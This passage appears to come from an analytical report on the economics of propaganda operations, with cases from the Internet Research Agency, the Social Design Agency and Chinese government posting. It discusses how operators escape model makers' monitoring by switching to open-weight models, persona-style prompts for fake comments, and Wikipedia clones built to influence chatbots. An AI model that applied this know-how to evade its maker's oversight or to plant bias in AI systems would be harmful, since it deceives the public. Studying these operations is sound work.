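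The table keeps the cost of a human-written post at $0.44, α at 5 and the invented distribution cost at $0.44. It raises p to 0.95 for the 2026 models, a guess that is cautious given what GPT-3 could do. The last row adds a reviewer who reads only one post in twenty, which Musser's formula does not include.

| Case | Writing cost per post | Total with distribution | Saving on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
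| People write everything | $0.440 | $0.880 | None |
| 2023 example | $0.131 | $0.571 | 35% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, a person reviews every post | $0.122 | $0.562 | 36% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, a person reviews every post | $0.100 | $0.540 | 39% |
| GPT-6 Luna, a person reviews every post | $0.093 | $0.533 | 39% |
| GPT-6 Luna, a person reviews one post in twenty | $0.005 | $0.445 | 49% |

Astra costs 80 times as much as Luna, but choosing one over the other changes the cost of a post by only three cents. As long as a person reads every post, cheaper models save almost nothing more. The large drop in cost comes when people stop reading the posts, and even then the total saving cannot exceed 50 percent, because distribution costs stay the same.

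If operators skipped the review, about one post in twenty would go out with a flaw. In April 2023 a researcher found networks of Twitter accounts that had posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message as a tweet. One such slip could ruin a persona that took three years to build.

The second input to update is the gap between open-weight and hosted models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on a common index on December 3, 2026. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and the best hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A hosted model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones, perhaps because developers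 can tune their models to public tests.

For short political posts, the choice among these estimates makes little difference. The indexes measure hard reasoning and long technical tasks, and a complaint about a port lease requires neither. A model from a year ago can write one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models of a year earlier, so an operator can keep prompts hidden from the model's maker without needing a data center. If the operator instead paid Moonshot for access to Kimi, Moonshot could see the prompts.

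Suppose that 95 percent of a hosted model's posts and 93 percent of an open-weight model's are usable, and that both cost as much to run as Kimi. The operator then saves money by switching to the open-weight model once the hosted model's maker detects more than about one output in 3,300. Over 10 million posts, switching costs about $21,500 on a writing bill of roughly $1 million, compared with $93,000 on a bill of $1.3 million in the 2023 example. Monitoring now imposes very little cost on operators willing to run an open-weight model.

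Yet OpenAI keeps catching propagandists on ChatGPT. One explanation is that it detects only a tiny fraction of the misuse, so staying is still cheaper than leaving. Another is that operators care more about convenience than cost. Musser suspected the second, pointing out that Russia made little use of deepfakes (realistic fake videos) for years after they became possible. He thought ease of use might influence propagandists more than capability. Both explanations could be true, and cost figures alone are not enough to tell them apart.

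A maker can also train its model to refuse requests for propaganda. In the formula this lowers p₁, and if p₁ falls below p₂, the operator prefers the open-weight model from the start, whether or not anyone is monitoring. Refusals probably affect planning more than writing, since a request for a campaign plan against a politician is much easier to recognize than a request for one irritated comment.

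### Entry, scale and the missing terms

Under Musser's model, starting an influence operation looks easy. The ministry that wants to stop a port lease needs 120,000 posts a year. Writing them by hand at 15 an hour takes 8,000 hours, or about four full-time staff. If a model writes the posts and a reviewer reads them all, the work takes about 1,700 hours, which is less than one full-time job. If the reviewer reads one post in twenty, it takes about 84 hours. A press officer could do that alongside other duties, as could a motivated person working without an employer.

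In the model, large producers have almost no cost advantage over small ones, because fixed costs are small and each additional post costs the same, whether it is the thousandth or the ten-millionth. Any other advantage of size has to come from parts of an operation that Musser left out, such as accounts, audiences and management.

Two hypothetical producers pay the same for text, but the larger one spreads its accounts over many campaigns and pays $0.22 a post for distribution, while the smaller one pays $0.44. When people write every post, at $0.44 each, the larger producer's total is $0.66 a post against $0.88, so it is 25 percent cheaper. When text costs half a cent, the totals are $0.225 and $0.445, and the larger producer is 49 percent cheaper. Cheaper text nearly doubles its percentage advantage even though its accounts haven't changed. The advantage would shrink again if distribution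 became cheaper for everyone, so the forecast for producers depends mostly on the price of distribution, which the model does not include.

The cost model also leaves out management. Musser expected private contractors to adopt models sooner than government offices, because contractors keep what they save. He speculated that an agency might avoid the technology if its standing depends on how many people it employs. Such an agency could keep paying $0.44 a post for a long time.

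The model also measures only the cost of a post, not its effect. This may understate the benefit of switching, since machine-written posts can also be harder to detect. But reviewers may contribute more than the formula assumes. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, reports that in the experiment comparing GPT-3's articles with real propaganda, the machine's articles became as persuasive as the real ones, or more so, when people edited the prompts and picked the best results. The last row of the table removes that selection work. Newer models may not need it, but an operator who drops the reviewer to save nine cents a post can't easily check whether that is true.

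## The Internet Research Agency, a factory staffed by people

Musser's model estimates the cost of a post but leaves out the people who worked around the writers. Those people are easiest to count at the Internet Research Agency, the Saint Petersburg troll farm behind the 2014 chemical-plant hoax. The agency registered as a company in July 2013, and its staff at first posted in Russian, praising the government and attacking its critics. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with large government contracts, funded it through his companies. The staff wrote their posts themselves, so the agency is a baseline for what a model could replace.

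### Staff and money

The agency was bad at keeping secrets. Two Russian journalists got inside within weeks of its registration by posing as job applicants, according to GIJN's *How They Did It*. In 2014 hackers leaked several hundred emails, and BuzzFeed's *Documents Show How Russia's Troll Army Hit America* used them to report the agency's quotas and budgets. BuzzFeed could not prove that the emails were genuine, and the manager who had supposedly received them denied working there. But nobody had shown any of the hackers' other leaks to be false, and later evidence fits the emails well.

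Global Voices (2015) obtained more documents through a local newspaper. In October 2017 the Russian business daily RBC published a long investigation, known in English mainly from two summaries, Mother Jones' *Russian Journalists Just Published a Bombshell Investigation About a Kremlin-Linked “Troll Factory”* (2017) and Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory's U.S. operations* (2017). American prosecutors indicted the agency in February 2018 (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*). That September an FBI agent described the chief accountant's budgets in an affidavit (Holt, 2018, in *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova*).

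| Date | Staff | Budget | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | 25 on the new US project | Over $75,000 for the project's first month | BuzzFeed |
| Mid-2014 | Over 600 | Over $10 million for the year, if spending continued at the same rate | BuzzFeed |
| March 2015 | Over 400 in the main building | | Global Voices |
| Mid-2015 | 800 to 900 | | Mother Jones |
| July 2016 | Over 80 on the US project | | U.S. Department of Justice |
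| September 2016 | | Over $1.25 million for the month | U.S. Department of Justice |
| 2016 | | About $12 million spent in the year | Holt |
| 2017 | | About $12.2 million spent in the year | Holt |
| October 2017 | Over 250, with about 50 on the US project | | Meduza |

Reported staff totals differ. The two summaries of RBC's report also give different shares for staff who worked on the United States, a tenth in Mother Jones and up to a third in Meduza. Marat Burkhard, a former employee, said in 2015 that the agency had about 40 rooms with about 20 people in each. That makes about 800, which fits the Mother Jones figure for the middle of that year but is nearly double the one Global Voices gave in March. The budgets for 2016 and 2017 cover all of Prigozhin's influence work, which he called Project Lakhta and which included several news sites, so dividing them by the agency's staff would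 overstate the cost per troll.

The US project's finances are clearer. RBC estimated its salaries at about $1 million a year. Over two years, the project also spent about $120,000 on advertisements and $80,000 on about 100 American activists, who organized about 40 protests without knowing who was paying. Wages made up roughly 90% of the known spending.

The agency bought little of its audience. In the first half of 2018, Project Lakhta budgeted about $84,000 for Facebook and Instagram advertisements and for Twitter bloggers and accounts, less than 1 percent of a proposed budget of over $10 million. Most of the agency's followers came from staff posting every day for months or years, which is how one fake account, "Tennessee GOP", passed 100,000 followers. The same wages paid for writing and distribution, which the cost model treats as separate expenses. A generative model that writes the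 text would therefore not eliminate all of those wages.

### A day's work

Burkhard spent two months in a department that commented on the websites of Russian towns. In RFE/RL's *One Professional Russian Troll Tells All*, he describes 12-hour shifts, two days on and two days off, with a quota of 135 comments of at least 200 characters each. He worked in a team of three. One member criticized the authorities, and the other two argued back, one with a picture and one with a link. They staged this argument on 35 forums a day, though Burkhard doubted that any real people read it.

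He earned 45,000 rubles a month, about $790 at the time, as long as he met the quota. At 15 shifts a month, that comes to about 39 cents a comment, close to the 44-cent average in Musser's model. Employees who knew foreign languages earned 65,000 rubles or more, and the managers who checked the comments earned 70,000 to 80,000. Arriving a minute late cost 500 rubles.

The pace barely changed between 2013 and 2018. Recruits in 2013 had to write about 100 comments a day. A man who joined in 2018 told RFE/RL's *Inside The 'Propaganda Kitchen'* that his quota was about 120 in 11 hours, or 11 an hour, the same rate as Burkhard's. Davies (2017) reports that another former employee remembered about 200 comments. All these rates fall within the range Musser assumed.

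Output could fall far short of quotas, though. The 2014 plan for the US project required each worker to post 50 comments on news articles and 50 tweets a day, and to run six Facebook accounts with at least three posts a day. That makes 118 items a day if every account needed its own three posts. BuzzFeed News' *New Leaked Documents Show Russian Trolls Targeting Obama, Harry Potter Fans* lists what the project's trial produced between April 10 and May 21: about 2,500 comments, 1,220 tweets, 85 Facebook posts, 175 forum posts and five videos. If the project's 25 staff had all met the quota, they would have produced that many items in less than two days. Some of them were surely managers, and the project was new, but estimates of a troll farm's output based on its quotas are likely to be far too high.

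The US project later became more careful. Its staff worked day and night shifts so they could post at times that suited American time zones, and they received lists of American holidays. Managers tracked audience size and engagement, told staff what mix of text, images and video to use, and reviewed posts for authenticity. In September 2016 a reviewer criticized the person running the Facebook group "Secured Borders" for publishing too few posts critical of Hillary Clinton. According to RBC, bonuses depended on how people in the targeted communities reacted.

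All this checking was the agency's response to a real principal-agent problem. In 2013 a recruit told one of the undercover journalists that he copied texts from Wikipedia because nobody above him read the posts.

### How many of the staff were writers

None of these sources counts staff by job. The indictment names 12 employees and describes only four of them mainly as writers, researchers or operators of personas, but prosecutors naturally focused on the bosses. The agency's departments are a better starting point. The indictment lists graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimization, IT and finance, and Burkhard mentions a video department. Lyudmila Savchuk, a journalist who worked undercover at the agency in early 2015, remembers whole teams that only created fake profiles (DIIS's *My life as a troll*). The man hired in 2018 describes a department that compiled files on political enemies.

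That makes eight departments whose main job was not writing posts. Burkhard's department had 20 people, and departments in 2018 had about 15 each. If the eight were of similar size and each room of 20 had one or two managers, the 800 staff divide roughly as follows.

| Work | People | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and posting | 560 to 640 | 70 to 80% |
| Design, video, research, profile creation and technical support | 120 to 160 | 15 to 20% |
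| Managing and reviewing | 40 to 80 | 5 to 10% |

This is a rough estimate. If the agency had 400 staff and the eight departments were the same size, the writers' share would drop to between 50 and 65 percent. Writers were probably also a smaller share of the US project, which had its own data analysts and did work that had little to do with posting. Two employees toured nine American states in June 2014 to gather intelligence. In spring 2015 the staff falsely promised New Yorkers free hot dogs on Facebook to test whether they could organize an event from Saint Petersburg, and people came.

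With 600 writers and 200 other staff, the agency could use a language model to run with a much smaller staff, but it would still need many people. Suppose a person reviews machine-written posts five times as fast as a person writes posts, as in the worked example of Musser's model. The agency would then need 120 reviewers instead of 600 writers, and its staff would fall from 800 to 320. If nobody reviewed the posts, it would still have 200 staff. To get much smaller than that, it would also have to automate design, research and supervision, and current models can do a good part of that work too.

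The saving is probably somewhat overstated, because the writers also had to set up fake accounts. The man hired in 2018 thought he had used more than 100 of them. He and his colleagues verified new accounts with a stack of SIM cards, took photographs from strangers' profiles, and flipped or recolored them so that search engines would not find the originals. A language model does not eliminate these tasks, although other software can speed them up.

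### Accounts as interchangeable parts

The agency's tweets show how it organized its accounts, much as the staff records do for its employees. In *Troll Factories*, Linvill and Warren (2018) started with 3,841 Twitter accounts that a congressional committee had tied to the agency and collected their tweets from June 2015 to December 2017. They excluded accounts that were inactive, unrelated or mainly in languages other than English, and sorted 1,133 of the rest by hand into five types. When the two researchers independently sorted the same 50 accounts, they agreed on almost all of them.

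| Type | Accounts | Tweets | Tweets per account | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right Troll | 617 | 663,740 | 1,076 | Anti-immigrant populism and support for Trump |
| Left Troll | 230 | 405,549 | 1,763 | Race and identity, with attacks on Clinton |
| News Feed | 54 | 567,846 | 10,516 | Links to real local news |
| Hashtag Gamer | 110 | 216,895 | 1,955 | Word games, some with political jokes |
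| Fearmonger | 122 | 10,161 | 83 | An invented story about poisoned Thanksgiving turkeys |

The News Feed accounts were 5 percent of the total but posted 30 percent of the tweets. They mostly passed on headlines from real local outlets, at a steady rate, under names such as "OnlineMemphis". Simple software could have done most of this, and a language model would add little. The Left and Right Trolls produced 57 percent of the tweets and were much harder to run, because their operators had to sound like angry Americans, which a language model can do cheaply.

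The types also behaved differently over time. Troll accounts tweeted in bursts. On October 6, 2016, the day before WikiLeaks began publishing the emails of Clinton's campaign chairman, Left and Right Trolls started at noon UTC and tweeted heavily for at least 14 hours. In the summer of 2017, the other types went quiet while the Right Trolls surged. Linvill and Warren concluded that the agency had built its accounts as interchangeable parts, each type with its own function, and moved effort among them as its needs changed. The published version, *Troll Factories* (Linvill and Warren, 2020), extends the data to cover 2009 to 2018 and keeps the same five types.

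The workers may have been less specialized than the accounts they ran. On September 12, 2016, activity began with the Hashtag Gamer accounts and then moved to the Right Troll accounts, and two days later the order was reversed. The simplest explanation is that the same shift switched from one set of accounts to the other, though tweets alone can't prove it. If so, the account, with its history and followers, was the specialized asset, and the labor was generic in Williamson's terms, because almost anyone on the shift could run the account. A model would then replace the operators more easily than the accounts.

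### Hiring outsiders in 2020

The agency's English had always been a weakness. In 2014 its trolls wrote sentences such as "The US is at the ende of failure." By 2020 people linked to the agency were trying to solve the problem by hiring outsiders.

In March 2020 Facebook and Twitter removed a network that people in Ghana and Nigeria had run on behalf of people in Russia. Facebook alone removed about 200 accounts and pages, many of them devoted to racial injustice in the United States. CNN, working with Linvill and Warren, traced part of the network to a house near Accra, where young Ghanaians worked for what looked like a human rights charity. Some of the people involved did not know they were working for Russians. The arrangement provided fluent English and hid Russian addresses, but it also meant that journalists could find the office and its employees.

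Peace Data, a website that Facebook exposed that September after a tip from the FBI, posed as an independent left-wing news outlet. Its editors were invented, with software-generated faces, but many of its writers were real freelancers who believed they were working for an ordinary client. Facebook found only 13 accounts and two pages behind it. After the exposure, freelancers told reporters how the editors had recruited them.

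In 2020 the operators could already generate an editor's face but still had to hire people to write the articles. A language model could now replace most of those writers. It could replace less of the work in Ghana, where the staff also ran the accounts.

### After the invasion of Ukraine

The agency survived repeated exposure and changed its name every few years, but its US project had shrunk to about 50 people by late 2017, and US Cyber Command reported knocking the agency offline during the 2018 congressional elections. It seems to have survived largely because the Russian government tolerated it, which fits the prediction that producers stay large where a state protects them.

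*Paths to Influence* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) reports that after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, accounts that investigators linked to the agency posted fake fact-checks. Each paired a genuine image with a doctored version and blamed Ukrainians for the forgery. File data showed that one person had made both at the same moment, and the supposed Ukrainian fake had never circulated on its own.

Cyber Front Z, which appeared in Saint Petersburg in March 2022, kept the old model almost unchanged. It presented itself on Telegram as a popular movement of patriots, but it paid staff to work shifts in an office and leave comments supporting the war. In August 2022 Meta said it had removed more than 1,000 of the operation's Instagram accounts. Meta linked the operation to people from the Internet Research Agency and judged its work clumsy.

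ChatGPT came out three months later. Linvill and Warren found that the agency or a successor kept operating until at least the summer of 2023. By then its patron, Prigozhin, had fallen out with the Kremlin. He led a brief mutiny in June, his media companies began to close within days, and he died in a plane crash in August. The best-documented troll farm lost its sponsor before anyone could see how it would use a good language model. Much of the Russian work aimed at Western countries had already moved to other contractors, including the Social Design Agency in Moscow.

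## The Social Design Agency and its leaked files

The Social Design Agency is a Moscow public relations firm, headed by Ilya Gambashidze, that specializes in election campaigns. One of its main clients is the Presidential Administration, the office that serves Vladimir Putin. The US State Department has described the agency and its partner company Structura as "influence-for-hire firms", according to France 24's *Ilya Gambashidze* (2024). Since 2022 the agency has run Doppelgänger, a campaign named after its cloned websites. Its operators register web addresses that resemble those of real newspapers, publish invented articles in the papers' designs, and send readers there through Facebook advertisements and fake profiles. Its main aim is to weaken Western support for Ukraine.

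The agency was doing this work before ChatGPT came out and is still doing it four years later. Its records can therefore show what a contractor does when good language models become available, which the Internet Research Agency's records could not.

### Three sets of documents

American prosecutors published the earliest set of files in September 2024. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024) is an FBI agent's sworn statement supporting the seizure of 32 web addresses. It includes the Social Design Agency's notes from meetings with Sergei Kiriyenko, Putin's first deputy chief of staff. The agent states that the Social Design Agency, Structura and ANO Dialog worked under the "direction and control" of the Presidential Administration.

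Later that month, European newspapers reported on thousands of files that an anonymous source had given to Delfi Estonia and the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Laine and Morozova (2024), in *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory*, describe quotas, meeting notes and reports to the client. Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025), in *Influence by Design*, checked that the files were real by comparing 452 cartoons from the leak with advertisements that researchers had already collected from Facebook. They found 76 of the cartoons in 360 advertisements. In three cases, the cartoon appeared in an advertisement on the day the artist made it.

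A smaller leak followed in May 2026. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West*, describe several dozen project files and screenshots of chats between the agency's staff and Kremlin officials. Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*, count 73 files from May 2023 to April 2026. Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, assumes the leak is genuine, according to osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*. But many of the files have no clear author, so some may come from officials or other contractors.

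Most of this material is what the agency, as a contractor, told its client or planned to tell it. It is good evidence of how the agency organized its work, but not of what that work achieved.

### Who works there

Estimates of the agency's size vary. Britain sanctioned 49 of its staff in May 2026, including writers, translators and video makers. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) describes a team of hundreds, but that includes Foreign Ministry staff and political strategists who may never have been on the agency's payroll. A staff of somewhat over 100 would fit both figures.

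The staff described in the 2024 files include "ideologists", eight "commentators" and a "bot farm operator". Others drew cartoons, made videos or monitored the foreign press. If the agency had about 100 people, 8 percent were commentators. At the Internet Research Agency, probably 70 to 80 percent of the staff wrote and posted. The comparison is rough because some of the Social Design Agency's other employees also wrote, mainly articles and briefs.

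In its plans, writing is also one job among several. According to Re:Baltica's *Confrontation with Russia leads to poverty*, a proposed office for Latvia would have had departments for analyzing the country's politics, writing texts, making videos and memes, distributing the material, and maintaining accounts. A proposed center in Kaliningrad would have had units for monitoring, content, IT, legal advice and translation. It is unclear whether either opened.

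In the last working days of 2023, someone at the agency wrote a brief about homeless children in France. It cited a real magazine article about a UNICEF report and blamed the children's situation on French support for Ukraine. The agency also made a video for it. From January 7, Facebook ran five advertisements based on the brief, some with the agency's cartoons, and they reached more than 180,000 French users. The agency responded faster to the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, and two days later its advertisements were accusing Ukraine of selling weapons to terrorists.

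The Social Design Agency worked differently from the troll farm in Saint Petersburg, whose US project spent only about $120,000 on advertisements in two years. Bouchaud and colleagues estimate that the agency paid Facebook's owner, Meta, at least $455,000 for advertisements between June 2022 and July 2024. These brought readers to accounts with no history, at least 170 of them fake, which the agency could lose without much harm.

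### Quotas and 33.9 million comments

The agency set quotas for almost everything. The Latvian plan for July and August 2022 called for 8 to 10 posts and 40 to 60 comments a day. One employee of the Internet Research Agency could have written that daily quota in half a shift. A project for Germany and France called for 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments on articles, and one for Ukraine called for 50,000 comments a month across 20 regions.

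According to an internal report, the agency produced 39,899 "content units" for social media in the first four months of 2024, including 4,641 videos and 2,516 memes and graphics. Its bots, which it called the "Russian Digital Army", supposedly posted 33.9 million comments in the same period.

That is about 280,000 comments a day. At Marat Burkhard's quota of 135 comments per shift, writing them would take more than 2,000 people working every day. The eight commentators would each have had to write 35,000 a day. Software must have posted nearly all of them, and most were probably copies or slight variations. The figure of 39,899 content units is easier to believe, because it comes to 330 a day, or about three for each of 100 employees.

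The larger number is doubtful even as a count of what bots posted, because the agency did the counting and had an incentive to report a high figure to its client. The total also doesn't show how many comments the platforms deleted within minutes or how many anybody read. Linna (2025), a research report on the campaign, still gives it as the number of comments the agency spread around the world, without warning that it came from the agency's own report.

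Facebook's billing records are a better guide to the audience, because Facebook had to measure what it charged for. The 2024 leak contains 480 screenshots of the agency's advertising accounts. They show that between May and July 2022, the agency spent about $48,000 on ads that received at least 15.2 million views and 74,000 clicks through to its websites. Roughly one view in 200 led to a click, and each click cost about 65 cents. The records don't show whether anyone who clicked finished an article or believed it.

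### How exposure became proof of success

The agency could not easily show the Kremlin that it had changed anyone's mind, so it offered substitutes such as opinion polls. Its performance indicators included 20 percent support for the far-right party Alternative for Germany, and the same for the National Rally in France. Both parties had many other reasons to gain votes. After the European Parliament elections of June 2024, the agency still reported "a serious success" on social media. In the same document, it warned that far-right politicians may still support Ukraine, as Italy's Giorgia Meloni does.

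Another substitute was publicity about the campaign. In June 2023 the agency assigned its monitoring team to follow news about Doppelgänger. By September the team was collecting the most significant mentions in the foreign press for a report on the agency's work. Lyndell describes a folder for the Presidential Administration that held both articles debunking the agency's stories and posts repeating them. In one report the staff wrote that the "collective West" was seriously concerned about the project's effectiveness, and attached Western articles as evidence. Gambashidze's promotional video for clients also presents exposure as a victory.

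Meta reported finding more than 40 million posts with misinformation in Europe in the first half of 2023. In one leaked analysis, the agency's analysts wanted to know how many of these were the agency's own, so they went through nine months of posts by one fact-checking organization in each of four countries. They concluded that the campaign had succeeded in France and Germany, and recommended expanding in Italy and Spain. Because the fact-checkers had chosen what to debunk, the analysis measured their attention and could not show how many people had seen the originals.

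*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, a 2025 study by Pamment and Tsurtsumia published by Lund University and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, draws on more than 3,000 of the leaked documents. They found that some Western analyses had overestimated the campaign's impact, and that countermeasures had not had the intended effect because the Social Design Agency used them to strengthen its own position. Rid read the 2024 files similarly. In his view, anxious Western coverage helped the campaign more than its operators did, and helped the operators justify their funding to the Kremlin.

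According to the agency's minutes, participants at a June 2024 meeting heard that political advertising on Facebook had become impossible in Germany, while "loopholes" remained in France, Italy and Poland. Staff discussed running pictures of celebrities and cats with less politics in the text. Meta's blocking had clearly made the agency's work harder but had not stopped it.

Some of the stories did spread. In late 2023, Republican members of Congress, including JD Vance, repeated a claim that money for Ukraine was paying for yachts, which would rate a 5 on the Breakout Scale. The agency filed the reposts in its folder for the Kremlin. But the English version had appeared on DC Weekly, a fake news site run by a man who worked with another Russian group, Storm-1516, so it is unclear how much credit the agency deserves. Lyndell concludes overall that the team has had more failures than successes.

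Reports in the 2026 leak count views just as generously. In June 2025 a fake news video claimed that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought his mother an apartment in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes an internal report, created within a week, which estimated that the story could have reached 86 million views and attributed just over 10 million to 19 "project contractors". RFE/RL could not verify the larger number, but two accounts on X had about 3.5 million views between them, so the story did have a real audience. Still, the headline figure for the client was more than eight times the contractors' figure.

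This is another case of the principal-agent problem, but here the contractor as a whole had an incentive to overstate its results, and its opponents supplied some of the evidence.

### A client inside the contractor's chat

The 2026 leak shows that the client monitored the work more closely than one would expect of a government that had outsourced it. The leaked screenshots, apparently from the account of Sofia Zakharova, a senior official in the Presidential Administration, show a workplace chat system that both sides used. Users went by aliases such as "Bruce Lee" and "Immanuel Kant". Zakharova handled funding and received project reports, and once wrote that she was waiting for approval from "SVK", Kiriyenko's initials. The agency is nominally a private company but operates much like a department of its client. This fits the expectation that covert sponsors will supervise their contractors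 closely.

The 2024 leak had evidently alarmed her. According to gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, she drew up questions for Gambashidze about why he had taken notes at closed meetings and whether he worked for a foreign intelligence agency. His notes had become exhibits in the FBI's affidavit. In June 2025 another user told her how often Gambashidze came to the office and that staff were disconnecting webcams and microphones. The notes illustrate the conflict Jacob Shapiro describes between control and secrecy. They helped the agency follow its instructions, but once they leaked they identified the people who had given those instructions, and the chats that replaced the notes also leaked.

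The files also connect the Presidential Administration with physical provocations abroad. One report covers six operatives who left pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centers in and around Paris in September 2025. A Serbian court convicted three men over the operation and found that Russian intelligence had directed them. In the chats, a user with the alias "Edward Bernays" told Zakharova about similar acts, including one against synagogues, and sent her press coverage.

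gnidaproject thinks it highly likely that "Bernays" has ties to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The argument is indirect. In 2023 someone painted Stars of David on buildings in Paris, and a source in the Presidential Administration told the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, that GRU agents had organized it. "Bernays" was discussing operations of the same type. Bots associated with the Social Design Agency had spread photographs of the stars, according to VIGINUM. That is reasonable evidence of cooperation between the agency and military intelligence, but it does not identify "Bernays".

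It is also hard to say which organization did what. gnidaproject believes that the chat system served all the contractors working on foreign propaganda for the Presidential Administration. It attributes the reports on the Burj Khalifa story to Storm-1516, while RFE/RL links the same story to the Social Design Agency. If gnidaproject is right, one office in the Kremlin was coordinating several producers, and journalists may be attributing the others' work to the best-known one. Any count of producers that relies on takedown reports would have a similar problem.

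### When the models arrived, and what changed

The earliest clear date for the agency's use of generative models is June 20, 2023, nearly seven months after ChatGPT's release. Minutes from that day mention using ChatGPT for memes and cartoons in the style of Monet, Gauguin and Kandinsky. ChatGPT could not generate images at the time, so the staff either wanted ideas and captions from it or were using its name for AI tools in general.

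The agency may have started using chatbots to write comments soon after. The 2024 leak contains many instructions such as "Write a 400-character comment from a 38-year-old American woman", followed by the opinion she should hold. Laine and Morozova present them as instructions for commentators, which is plausible, but they also look like chatbot prompts because they specify a length, a persona and a message. The American example calls for a complaint about aid to Israel as well as Ukraine, so it probably dates from after October 2023, when the agency already knew about ChatGPT. The wording alone doesn't show whether people or a chatbot wrote the comments.

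Recorded Future (2024) found that the agency had been running a second campaign, Operation Undercut, since at least December 2023, using videos with AI-generated voiceovers. The FBI's affidavit also mentions advertisements that the operators had made partly with AI tools. Lyndell reports that the strategists also use AI to identify each country's most sensitive political issues.

By 2026 AI had become part of the agency's product. A file called "Projects 2026" lists eight projects and their targets. The Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026* includes an English translation.

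| Project | Target audience | Main monthly targets |
|---|---|---|
| Fake think tank with four websites | Readers in English, German, French and Spanish | 230 texts, 500 images, 300 social media posts |
| Opinion-leader circles | Followers of prominent accounts | 2,000 messages, with daily collection of posts from 10,000 accounts |
| Opinion tracker | France | 1,000 republished posts by opposition figures |
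| Self-populating knowledge base | Germany | 100 edited articles, 500 cases of "training" AI platforms |
| AI News | France | 90 video clips, each in six formats |
| Russian Wave | Russian, French and German readers | 400 original texts, 800 translations or adaptations |
| Yerevan First! | Armenia | 400 texts, 10 videos |
| Self-populating knowledge base | Armenia | Same as for Germany |

The knowledge bases are copies of Wikipedia with selected articles rewritten. Staff would edit only 100 articles a month in a German database that already had more than 200,000 pages, so nearly all of its pages are plain copies. Baker and Bengani report that the sites are meant to influence search engines and chatbots. The file does not define "training" a chatbot. Its target of 500 a month is five times the number of edited articles, so the agency presumably counts the same article more than once across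 the six platforms it lists. The Armenian sites had little time to have an effect. Bloomberg found three that dated from January 2026, but their web host suspended them. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, whom the agency was trying to unseat, won the June election decisively.

Together the eight projects call for about 2,000 texts a month. These include 400 original long articles, which would need 19 full-time writers if each article took one writer a day. Translating and adapting the planned 800 long articles and news items a month for France and Germany would need more people. An agency of about 100 people could hardly do this along with its videos, cartoons and older campaigns unless models did much of the drafting and translating. These are only targets, though, and the Internet Research Agency's new US project fell far short of its targets.

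There is no sign that models shrank the staff. The agency's artists were still drawing cartoons for Facebook in April 2024, ten months after the meeting about ChatGPT, and Britain's 2026 list includes writers, translators and video makers. Particular jobs may have been cut, but the published accounts contain no series of staff lists from before and after. The number of projects grew, and the agency planned to hire its own contractor to build the software for one of them.

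Advertising is the only part of the budget with figures over time. Bouchaud and colleagues estimate that spending on Facebook ads rose from about $24,000 a month in late summer 2023 to at least $32,000 a month between April and July 2024. They applied 2022 prices to the ads they had detected, so better detection could explain some of the rise. The increase still fits the make-or-buy prediction that money will shift from text to distribution. When Facebook closed its accounts, the Social Design Agency had no large audience of its own that it could reach instead.

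## Chinese police units and the companies that supply them

The Social Design Agency is one contractor answering to one office in the Kremlin, whereas in China thousands of government offices help steer public opinion and a large industry sells them software and services to do it. Most of this effort targets people in China, but police units and some companies also work on foreign platforms. Researchers have records of the work from before and after good language models arrived.

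### One district's emails

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger published the emails of the Internet Propaganda Office in Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province, southern China. Government employees had written social media posts on the office's orders and sent it copies to claim credit. King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 of these posts from the emails for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017).

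King and colleagues found no evidence that the Chinese government paid members of the public half a yuan a post to argue with its critics, the belief that gave these commentators the name "50-cent party". More than 200 government agencies, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court, wrote 99.3 percent of the posts they studied. The propaganda office wrote 21 percent. The researchers also looked for bots and concluded that people had written every post.

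Hardly any of the posts argued with anyone. About 80 percent were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. They came in bursts, often when officials feared unrest. At 5:30 p.m. one day, the district circulated an email about riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang. By 8 p.m. it was telling the city government that it had produced hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues inferred that the posts were meant to distract people from events that could bring crowds into the streets, but they could not measure whether the posts did so.

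Their estimate of 448 million posts a year for the whole country comes from scaling up this one district.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked posts from one year | Direct count | 30,215 |
| All posts in Zhanggong | 30,215 × 1,031 / 202 | 154,216 |
| Posts per internet user in Zhanggong | 154,216 / 290,446 | 0.531 |
| All posts in Jiangxi | 0.531 × 20.05 million users | 10.65 million |
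| Posts per internet user in Jiangxi | 10.65 million / 14.68 million users | 0.7255 |
| All posts in China | 0.7255 × 617.58 million users | 448 million |

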